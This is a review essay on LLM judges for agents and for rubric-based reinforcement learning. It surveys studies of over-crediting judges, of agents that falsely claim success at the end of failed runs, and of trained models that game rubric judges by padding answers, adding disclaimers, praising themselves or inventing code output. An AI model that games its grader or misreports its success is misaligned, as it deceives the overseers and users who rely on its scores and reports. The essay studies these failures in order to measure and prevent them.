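Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a bad run does more harm than failing a good one. A wrongly failed run leads to a retry or a discarded sample, whereas a wrongly passed one inflates the agent's success rate, hides faults introduced by an update, and can lead developers to choose the worse of two agents. This argument assumes that retries are safe. If an agent has already issued a refund and the judge fails the run, a retry might issue a second one.

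Agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer service runs by eight models. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's last message claimed success. Five judges could barely tell these runs from real successes. The best ROC-AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it only when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The judges rated runs in which the agent admitted failure lower than runs in which it falsely claimed success. All five judges are more than a year old, so current models may do better.

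### Tuning a rubric on known outcomes

The method in the August study is called RubricForge. It changes the text of the rubric and leaves the judge's weights alone:

1. Start with a general handwritten rubric for judging agents.
2. Have the judge apply it to a few runs whose outcomes are known.
3. Show a model the runs that the judge got wrong, with their true outcomes, and ask it to rewrite the rubric. The new text must describe evidence that is visible in the run.
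4. Test the new rubric on a separate set of runs.
5. After about 200 judgments, keep the version that agrees best with the outcomes in the separate set, and use it unchanged on new runs.

The judge reads only the trajectory, so it applies the finished rubric without seeing the outcome. But outcomes guided every revision of the rubric and the choice of the final version. Without labelled runs, the method returns the rubric it started with.

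The researchers tested it on τ-bench, where agents serve customers of a shop and an airline, and on WebShop, where agents buy products that match a description. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both agent and judge. For τ-bench, the researchers used 85 runs to revise the rubric, 26 to select it and 62 to test it, with no task appearing in more than one set. The final rubric has five criteria: the agent authenticates the user, verifies the order, fulfils the request with the user's explicit confirmation, calls tools without errors and communicates clearly.

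### Three fewer false passes

Of the 62 test runs, 10 succeeded and 52 failed. The table compares RubricForge with the rubric it started from and some simpler baselines.

| Judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed | Agreement with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricForge | 6 (11.5%) | 2 | 77.4% |
| Starting rubric | 9 (17.3%) | 2 | 72.6% |
| Starting rubric and four labelled examples | 17 (32.7%) | 3 | 61.3% |
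| Fail every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |
| Pass every run | 52 | 10 | 16.1% |

Quinn and colleagues say that RubricForge over-credits "roughly half as often" as the starting rubric, but false passes fell by only a third, from nine to six. The two judges disagreed on just three runs, and RubricForge was right each time. If they were equally good, one or the other would be right in all three disagreements about a quarter of the time. Quinn and colleagues accept that the difference in overall agreement isn't significant (p = 0.248) and present the lower false-pass rate as the real gain. But both differences come from the same three runs, so the drop in false passes is no more certain than the improvement in agreement.

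The new rubric may simply have made the judge stricter. With the starting rubric, the judge passed 11 runs, 9 of which had actually failed. Changing three of those passes to fails at random would have caught three failed runs about half the time (9/11 × 8/10 × 7/9 = 0.51). The selection step also rewards strictness. Only 4 of the 26 runs in the selection set had succeeded, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with 22 outcomes, compared with 20 for the winning rubric.

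Even the improved judge can't certify an agent. It passed eight runs, and six of them had failed.

Because the rubric is plain text, a developer can see which criterion led to a verdict, but that explanation can still be wrong. In the run with the rejected payment, the judge correctly marked the request as unfulfilled, yet the first criterion the researchers list for catching this failure is user authentication, which is unrelated to the payment.

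### Other domains and other agents

There is little evidence that the gain carries over to other tasks. The three additional failures caught were all airline runs, and on the shop's customer service tasks each rubric passed 2 of 36 failed runs. A separate rubric tuned for WebShop passed 22 of 47 failed runs, compared with 23 for the generic one. The tuned rubric ranked the runs slightly better, but its scores were further from the true scores.

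Quinn and colleagues ran every agent on the same 7B model and didn't test a stronger judge. They expect the rubrics to work with other judges because the rubrics are only text, but they leave testing this to future work. They also didn't try a rubric from one domain in another. A criterion about verifying orders, for example, won't help judge a code change.

Advani's study also tests simple classifiers that learn from labelled runs which words in an agent's closing message go with false claims of success. On runs by models absent from the training data, they reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.90. When they were trained on one domain, airline or shop, and tested on the other, this fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised one classifier to between 0.79 and 0.83. A written rubric may transfer better than word counts, but it would be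 sensible to collect some known outcomes in each new domain before trusting it.

### What a judge can learn from the final reply

RubricForge's judge reads the whole trajectory. Some judges see only the user's request and the agent's reply, so they have no way to detect many faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and planted single faults in correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, such as issuing the right refund without first checking whether the customer is eligible.

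A 14B judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the correct originals just as often, because their requests and replies were identical to those in the faulty copies. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which gives zero for these four kinds of fault.

When the same model could see every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the agent's reply. In another 50 runs, the reply included an invented promise, worded in one of four ways. The judge caught one wording in all eight runs that used it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. It approved a reply that mentioned cancelling a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the run.

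### A judge that isn't told the outcome

In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (October 2026), Chen and colleagues know how each run ended but don't tell the judge. Their system, RuHarness, improves an agent by editing its harness, the software around the model, including its instructions, tools and memory. The judge is instructed to assess the behaviour "on its own terms" without guessing whether the run succeeded. For every violation, it must name the step and quote the offending action word for word.

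The blinding matters because RuHarness then uses the true outcomes to pick out the criteria that predict failure. One of its measures is

D = violation rate in failed runs − violation rate in successful runs

Suppose an agent checks its work equally hastily in 20 failed runs and 20 successful ones. A judge that knew the outcomes might call the check inadequate in 15 of the failures and 5 of the successes. D would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and hasty checking would look like a strong predictor of failure, although the behaviour was the same in both groups. In people, judging a decision by how it turned out is called outcome bias. A judge that knows the outcome may also see it as having been predictable all along (hindsight bias), and so treat a reasonable step as an obvious mistake. Hiding the outcome should reduce both biases. Chen and colleagues describe the risk as leaking success or failure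 labels into the assessment.

They never compared the blind judge with an informed one, so their results don't show how much the blinding helped. There is some indirect evidence that outside opinions sway judges. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. One of them had also received a false pre-screening note attributed to an expert. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see earlier scores. In the one case where the researchers tried an explicit warning, it didn't reduce the influence of those scores. This suggests that hiding the outcome is safer than asking a judge to ignore it.

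Even with RuHarness, a trajectory may include error messages or test results that reveal how the run ended, and the only safeguard then is an instruction telling the judge not to guess. The quotation rule makes accusations easy to check, but it does little to prevent over-crediting because a "satisfied" verdict needs only a one-sentence reason.

### Why the criteria had to change

In each round of RuHarness, a model reads the failed runs and proposes new criteria, the blind judge applies all the criteria, and the ten most useful ones guide the next changes to the harness. The system keeps a change only if it raises the agent's score on separate validation tasks. Like RubricForge, RuHarness uses outcomes to select criteria, even though the judge never sees those outcomes.

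As the harness improves, old criteria stop being useful. In one series of office tasks, the agent at first wrote scripts without running them. Once the harness required it to run them, it ignored the error messages. Later criteria covered whether the output file existed and had the right name. A criterion that the agent now rarely violates can't explain its remaining failures, so RuHarness sets it aside and brings it back if the problem returns.

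The table shows the average success rate on unseen tasks in five areas, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the model.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 44.2% |
| Updates without a rubric | 45.8% |
| Updates with the first rubric, never revised | 44.4% |
| Updates with all current criteria | 49.0% |
| Updates with the ten most useful criteria | 53.7% |

The best competing method reached 49.2%. With a fixed rubric, the agent's final score was almost the same as its starting score. Chen and colleagues note that the fixed rubric scored 1.4 points below no rubric, but that gap is too small to show that the fixed rubric is worse, because each area has only 36 to 100 test tasks. The 9.3-point gap between fixed and changing criteria is more convincing. RuHarness stayed ahead when the researchers repeated their comparison with competing methods in two settings, but they report no repeats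 for the versions in the table.

### Replacing the judge with fixed checks

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, proposes to do without a model judge for agents that answer questions from company records. The developer first runs the agent and records its tool calls. From this record, the software drafts a contract that lists which places the agent must search, which documents it may use and which dates apply. After a person has corrected the contract, a program scores the agent's answer and its tool calls:

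S = (w₁ · answer + w₂ · trajectory) · (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate at which the agent broke access or date rules. The weights depend on the question type. For questions about whether something happened, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, because a "no" is worth little unless the agent looked in the right places.

In Flynt's main example, an agent reported that nobody had created a certain wiki page, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. The answer scored 0 and the trajectory scored 0.273, for a total of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two model judges scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85, and one credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity on the relevant date.

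This is a clear case of over-crediting, but it isn't a fair test of model judges because they saw only the question and the reply, like Mohammadi's weaker judge. The answer was also wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have caught it. Flynt mainly argues that an agent can give a correct answer based on evidence it shouldn't have used, but the agent's answer is wrong in all three worked examples.

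Where a program can do the checking, it always gives the same record the same score, and it can work from the recorded tool calls without touching the live system. There is no reason to use a model to judge whether an agent opened a file it had no permission to see.

But many questions have no such check. Flynt excludes style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality, which rules out much of what the bankers graded in BankerToolBench. The method also needs software that can record the agent's tool calls, and it can't detect evidence a developer has pasted into the prompt.

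Fixed rules can miss faults and can also be too rigid. The eight rules in Mohammadi's refund desk caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two. They missed invented promises because no rule checks the agent's reply. They also missed runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. An extra rule about the sequence of steps caught all 50 of those runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

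The two approaches can be combined. In the airline example, a program could detect that the last booking call returned an error, and a model could check whether the agent's reply claimed success anyway.

### Over-crediting when there is no right answer

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two conflicting values an agent favours, such as preventing harm or obeying a legitimate instruction. Neither choice is the correct outcome, so the only way to check the judge is to compare its judgments with people's. The judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, where 1 means partly met.

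Three psychologists scored 100 runs with the same rubrics, without knowing which model had produced each run or how the judge had scored it. The judge gave the same score as the human raters on 91.8% of 1,080 criteria. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave a 2 where the humans gave a 1, mistakenly giving full credit for a partly met criterion. This error is less serious than passing a failed booking. It may also partly cancel out when the researchers compare two values, because the same judge scores both.

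Some of the judge's leniency may come from its instructions. Dong and colleagues told the psychologists to give the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, but the prompt they published for the judge has no such rule.

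## Scale AI's 2026 experiment: higher rubric scores, worse answers

Over-crediting is especially harmful in training, because a model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much this happens.

Scale AI found that the rubric score can rise while the answers get worse, either because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric, even when applied correctly, leaves out something that matters. A better judge helps with the first problem but can't make up for missing criteria.

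### The training judges and the panel

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions, using GRPO and rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other settings the same. GPT-4o-mini is cheap and was also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

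A panel of three stronger models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's does not, the difference is probably due to mistakes by the training judge.

### The exploitation rate

A rising score can combine real improvement with judging errors. To separate them, the researchers checked the model every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met at this check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

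exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

Here is an invented example for a question about a sprained ankle.

| Criterion | Weight | Previous check | This check | Panel models that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends resting the ankle | 5 | unmet | met | 3 |
| Says when to get an X-ray, and why | 4 | unmet | met | 0 |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | unmet | met | 1 |
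| Advises raising the foot | 2 | met | met | 0 |

The first three criteria are new credits, with a total weight of 12. Of these, the X-ray criterion is the only one that all three panel models reject, so the rate is 4/12, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, the warning signs criterion would count too, and the rate would be 7/12, or 58%. The advice about raising the foot doesn't count because it isn't a new credit.

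The table shows the results. The middle columns describe each judge's verdicts on the untrained model's answers, compared with the panel's majority vote.

| Judge and field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
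| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge can be right 83% of the time and still get 39% of its new credits wrong because the untrained model meets few criteria. Suppose the model really meets 25 out of 100, roughly the panel's figure for medicine. At the error rates in the table, GPT-4o-mini would miss 7 of those and wrongly credit 10 others, so 10 of its 28 credits (36%) would be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B would get 5 of 27 wrong (19%). In medicine, the strong judge's exploitation rate stayed near the level its ordinary errors would produce, while the weak judge's rate started near that level and climbed well above it.

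Some of the climb could come from real improvements running out, which makes errors a larger share of the new credits even if their number doesn't grow. But training also stopped improving the answers, according to the panel's scores. With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to the end.

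Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost 19% of its gain, although the paper gives 25%. The model trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Using a larger model didn't prevent the problem. When the researchers trained 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored the larger models higher.

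### Three kinds of judge error

The four training runs produced 53,447 cases in which the whole panel rejected a new credit. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, and the descriptions fell into three kinds of error.

One real criterion in the rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table illustrates the errors by applying this criterion to invented answers.

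| Error | Share of cases | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| Infers something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, so the judge assumes the writer means dilution |
| Matches the topic too loosely | 29.4% | Says that the blood changes during pregnancy |

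The judges made the first kind of error even though they were instructed to pass a criterion only if every part of it was met. BankerToolBench's rule that each criterion should check only one thing would make this error less likely.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this reflects a general difficulty with checking rubrics, not the weaknesses of a particular model. However, GPT-5.4 was also on the panel that had rejected these credits, and it was instructed to explain why the judge had failed, not to check whether it had, so some of the cases may be panel errors.

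### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive. The researchers therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which doesn't need a judge. They calculate it at each check as follows:

1. Give the model in training both the prompt and the rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to those answers while it can see the rubric.
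3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the figure in step 2 from the one in step 3, and average the result over 300 prompts.

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more likely when the model can see the rubric. For example, if the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A typical token is then e^−0.3, or 74%, as likely without the rubric as with it. If training shrinks the gap to −0.2, the figure rises to 82%. A gap near zero means the model has learned to write as if it could see the rubric.

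In each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap shrank at first, then levelled off or widened partway through training, while with the strong judges it kept shrinking to the end. The gap was always smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training, which they could not do with the weak judges' own scores.

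The signal can't detect what a rubric leaves out, because it compares the model's normal behavior with answers written to satisfy that same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal showed steady progress while the answers got worse in other ways.

### An accurate judge and worse answers

For that run, the researchers compared the final model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel members made each comparison twice, with and without the rubric. They preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

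They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Over the course of training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

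The instructions for these ratings may have lowered the trained model's scores, because judges were supposed to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. The factual correctness scale is also based on the number of errors, so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if the same proportion of its claims are wrong. But a patient might act on any of those false claims, however long the answer is.

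Overall ratings fell in all four runs, but less with the strong judge. In medicine, they fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The decline was also smaller when the strong-judge medical model answered HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The answers' shorter length, 3,444 characters on average, is a more likely reason than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues point to. The panel didn't see those rubrics, so they can't have affected its ratings.

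### What the rubrics rewarded

To see what the medical model was learning, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by type of requirement. Criteria requiring an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those requiring it to leave something out carried 8.6%.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by original | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
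| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
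| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Criteria that forbid certain content were the only type the trained model met less often.

The imbalance is easy to understand, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could be false, rambling or overconfident. RubricHub also trained without penalties, which had lowered HealthBench scores. But HealthBench is also weighted towards presence criteria, which make up 76.1% of its weight, so it may not show the benefit of penalties well.

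The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only suggestive. When the model's answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they also tended to be longer (r = 0.53) and to contain more false claims (r = 0.20). But all three rose during training, so they would be correlated even if something else had made the answers longer. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the presence criteria met (r = −0.01), which suggests that longer answers contained more false claims because they made more claims overall. A direct test would be to retrain the model with more weight on absence criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for future work.

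*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, using the usual weighted sum. The model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the benchmark's physician-consensus criteria, which it had not trained on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which is that the reply should not bury the advice to seek care.

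The researchers then grouped the training criteria without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Adding up separate criteria therefore seems to cause part of the loss, because a model can make up for missing the most important point by meeting several easy ones. The imbalance between presence and absence criteria could still explain some of the rest.

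The reversal doesn't occur in every field. In dialogue and writing, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained models. In science, one judge preferred the original in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Because these judges disagree so much, the small decline that Scale AI's panel found in science with the strong judge is weak evidence.

### How far to trust the panel

The Scale AI experiment tested single answers to questions, not agents' work. The preference reversal with a strong judge comes only from the 7B model, and the researchers trained each model once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found its medical reversal in three separate runs, which makes it less likely that Scale AI's medical result was due to chance.

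Another limitation is that the reference is itself a group of language models. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field:

| Judge | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| The three panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so there is no strong reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. The strong judge's exploitation rates of 15% to 28% may partly reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. The weak judge's agreement with the experts was only about three to seven points lower than the panel's. The answers in this check came from older GPT-4 models, so the panel could be more or less accurate on the trained models' long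 answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound, because a credit counts as exploitation only if all three panel models reject it. It is a lower bound only if the three models rarely make the same mistake. Strong judges can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with reasoning judges got high ratings from the reference judge by learning to write answers that also deceived other judges.

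### Evidence that a cheap judge is good enough

Other studies from 2026 reached more favorable conclusions about imperfect judges. The largest is *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly at Handshake AI, trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to 12 different judges. Three frontier models then graded the results using the same kind of rubrics. The table shows scores for the 8B model on difficult HealthBench conversations.

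| Training judge | Judge's F1 against the frontier models | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Gemma 4 26B was one of the best training judges, although several others agreed more closely with the frontier models. Grading 1,000 tasks with it costs about $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over the three fields, the 8B models trained with Gemma scored only 0.01 below the best result. The researchers didn't train with any of the three frontier models, so they don't know whether one of those would have been a better judge.

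Training with a very poor judge can make a model worse. LFM2 24B's verdicts were right only about half the time. The 8B model still improved with LFM2 24B as its judge, but the 1.7B model's answers shrank to about one token. A judge's F1 score doesn't reliably predict such failures. Qwen3 8B matched Gemma 4 26B on F1, yet the model trained with Qwen3 8B as its judge did worse than the untrained model.

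Two smaller studies also found that small judge models can work well. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a science rubric score of 0.643 when they trained a model with a 1.7B judge, and 0.594 with an 8B judge. They used a probe to get the smaller judge's verdicts, while the larger judge wrote its verdicts out. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, once with a 3B judge and once with a 20B judge. The resulting models scored 0.260 and 0.261 on HealthBench.

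Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings were not consistently more accurate, but the models trained on them did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. One likely reason is that fewer answers in a group had the same score, which gave GRPO more to learn from.

The choice of judge still matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of five judges on medical and science questions and found that the resulting models differed substantially.

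These findings conflict with Scale AI's less than they seem to. Training with Scale AI's weak judge also improved the model's HealthBench score, by about 60% as much as training with the strong judge. A developer who mainly wants to save money might consider that good enough. The optimistic studies also measured success mainly with rubrics. Plesner and colleagues note that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. In their legal and financial experiments, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. They can't say whether the extra length was useful, and a comparison without rubrics might have found the same reversal that Scale AI did.

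### Random and systematic errors

The type of error may explain some of the remaining difference. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error, which occurs every time it writes a certain kind of answer, but not a random one.

When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the scores for a group of attempts in their April coding study, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, each advantage A became −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

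(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

When p is 0.2, the average is 0.6A, so the training signal is weaker but still points the right way. At this error rate, the trained models scored within about one percentage point of normally trained models, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points. With the 4B judge, by contrast, the model's score fell from an early peak of 0.704 to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

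In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two types of error directly. They trained small models on arithmetic problems and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors only slowed learning, as did systematically rejecting correct answers. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

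Systematically accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model's accuracy stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model began writing Python-like code and making up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model wrote along with each trigger. Answers that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic, but in the "python" answers the fake code replaced the arithmetic. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

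Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and reached a similar conclusion. They argue that the harm depends less on how often a judge is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat the behavior that triggers the error.

The errors at Scale AI seem to be of this repeatable kind. If a judge gives credit for mentioning the right topic, a model can raise its score by mentioning more topics. Broad coverage also makes some answers better, so the "Certainly" case is the closer comparison. That case also fits the way the panel's score rose and then levelled off. However, Egashira and colleagues did not test rubric rewards.

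The distinction doesn't explain why the Gemma judges worked so well, since real judges make systematic errors too. Gemma's errors may have been harder to exploit, or the rubric-based evaluation may have missed the damage. Researchers can test this more cleanly by planting biases in the judges. The distinction also doesn't explain the medical run with the strong judge, where the main problem was what the rubric left out. There is even less evidence for agents, as Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how judging errors affect agent training.

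## CHERRL: training against judges with known biases

An ordinary training run can't show which of a judge's biases a model has learned to exploit. In the Scale AI experiment, for example, Mahmoud and colleagues found only correlations between what the rubrics rewarded and how the answers got worse. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead gave a judge one known bias at a time. Their testbed is CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL.

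### Planting a bias

Two copies of Qwen3.5-27B judge every answer. One scores it against the rubric, from 0 to 1. The other only checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and its verdict adds a bonus:

training score = rubric score + 0.5 · b

The value of b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. An answer that earns half the rubric's credit and praises itself scores 1.0, the same as a perfect answer without self-praise. The model learns only from the total, but the researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately. If the total keeps rising while the rubric score stalls or falls, the model is exploiting the bonus. The researchers also trained a model without the bonus for comparison.

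They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, the medical conversations of HealthBench and the instruction-following prompts of VerInstruct. On each dataset they planted four biases in separate runs:

- **Words:** the answer uses particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free".
- **Tone:** it includes blessings or warm closing remarks, which is the closest of the four to flattery.
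- **Self-praise:** it commends itself.
- **Format:** it follows a set structure, such as three labelled parts.

They did not plant a bias towards length.

### How soon the model exploited each bias

The researchers date the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the bonus raises the average score by a set amount and the feature appears in a set share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and used the most common result. The range shows the earliest and latest results.

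| Bias and dataset | Start | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Words, HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Words, VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Tone, VerInstruct | never | – | – |
| Format, HealthBench | never | – | – |

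The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (10/90) / (17/83), or 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both.

The model took longest to exploit the biases with the lowest odds ratios. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever makes those answers good. This is plausible, but the pattern comes from only six runs. The researchers write that it also holds for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but their figures don't support this. With both bonuses, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct, yet the model exploited the word bias much earlier.

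A larger bonus sped up discovery. The word bias on HealthBench took hold at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

The model never exploited two of the biases, possibly because it rarely produced the rewarded features by chance. GRPO can reinforce a warm closing remark only if at least one answer in a group contains one, and such remarks are unusual in instruction-following tasks. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and longer training might have changed the result.

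Once discovered, habits seemed to spread faster when they were easier for the model to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the words, tone and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. In training, the favoured phrase on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. The favoured format on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

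### How much the exploitation cost

The table shows IFBench scores for the models trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench scores for those trained on HealthBench. IFBench tests instruction following.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With word bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With tone bonus | – | 43.2 |
| With format bonus | 27.3 | – |
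| With self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage, although it took the longest to appear. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have seen nothing wrong. A general benchmark might not have revealed the problem either. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus.

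The runs differ only in the bonus, so comparing them gives much better evidence of cause than a correlation within one run. Repeated runs would be needed to rule out chance for the smaller gaps. The planted biases are also simpler than those of a real judge, which overlap and don't add a fixed amount, such as half a point, for every compliment.

### Finding the start of exploitation from training logs

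Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a detector, an agent that reads the training log. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it became common.

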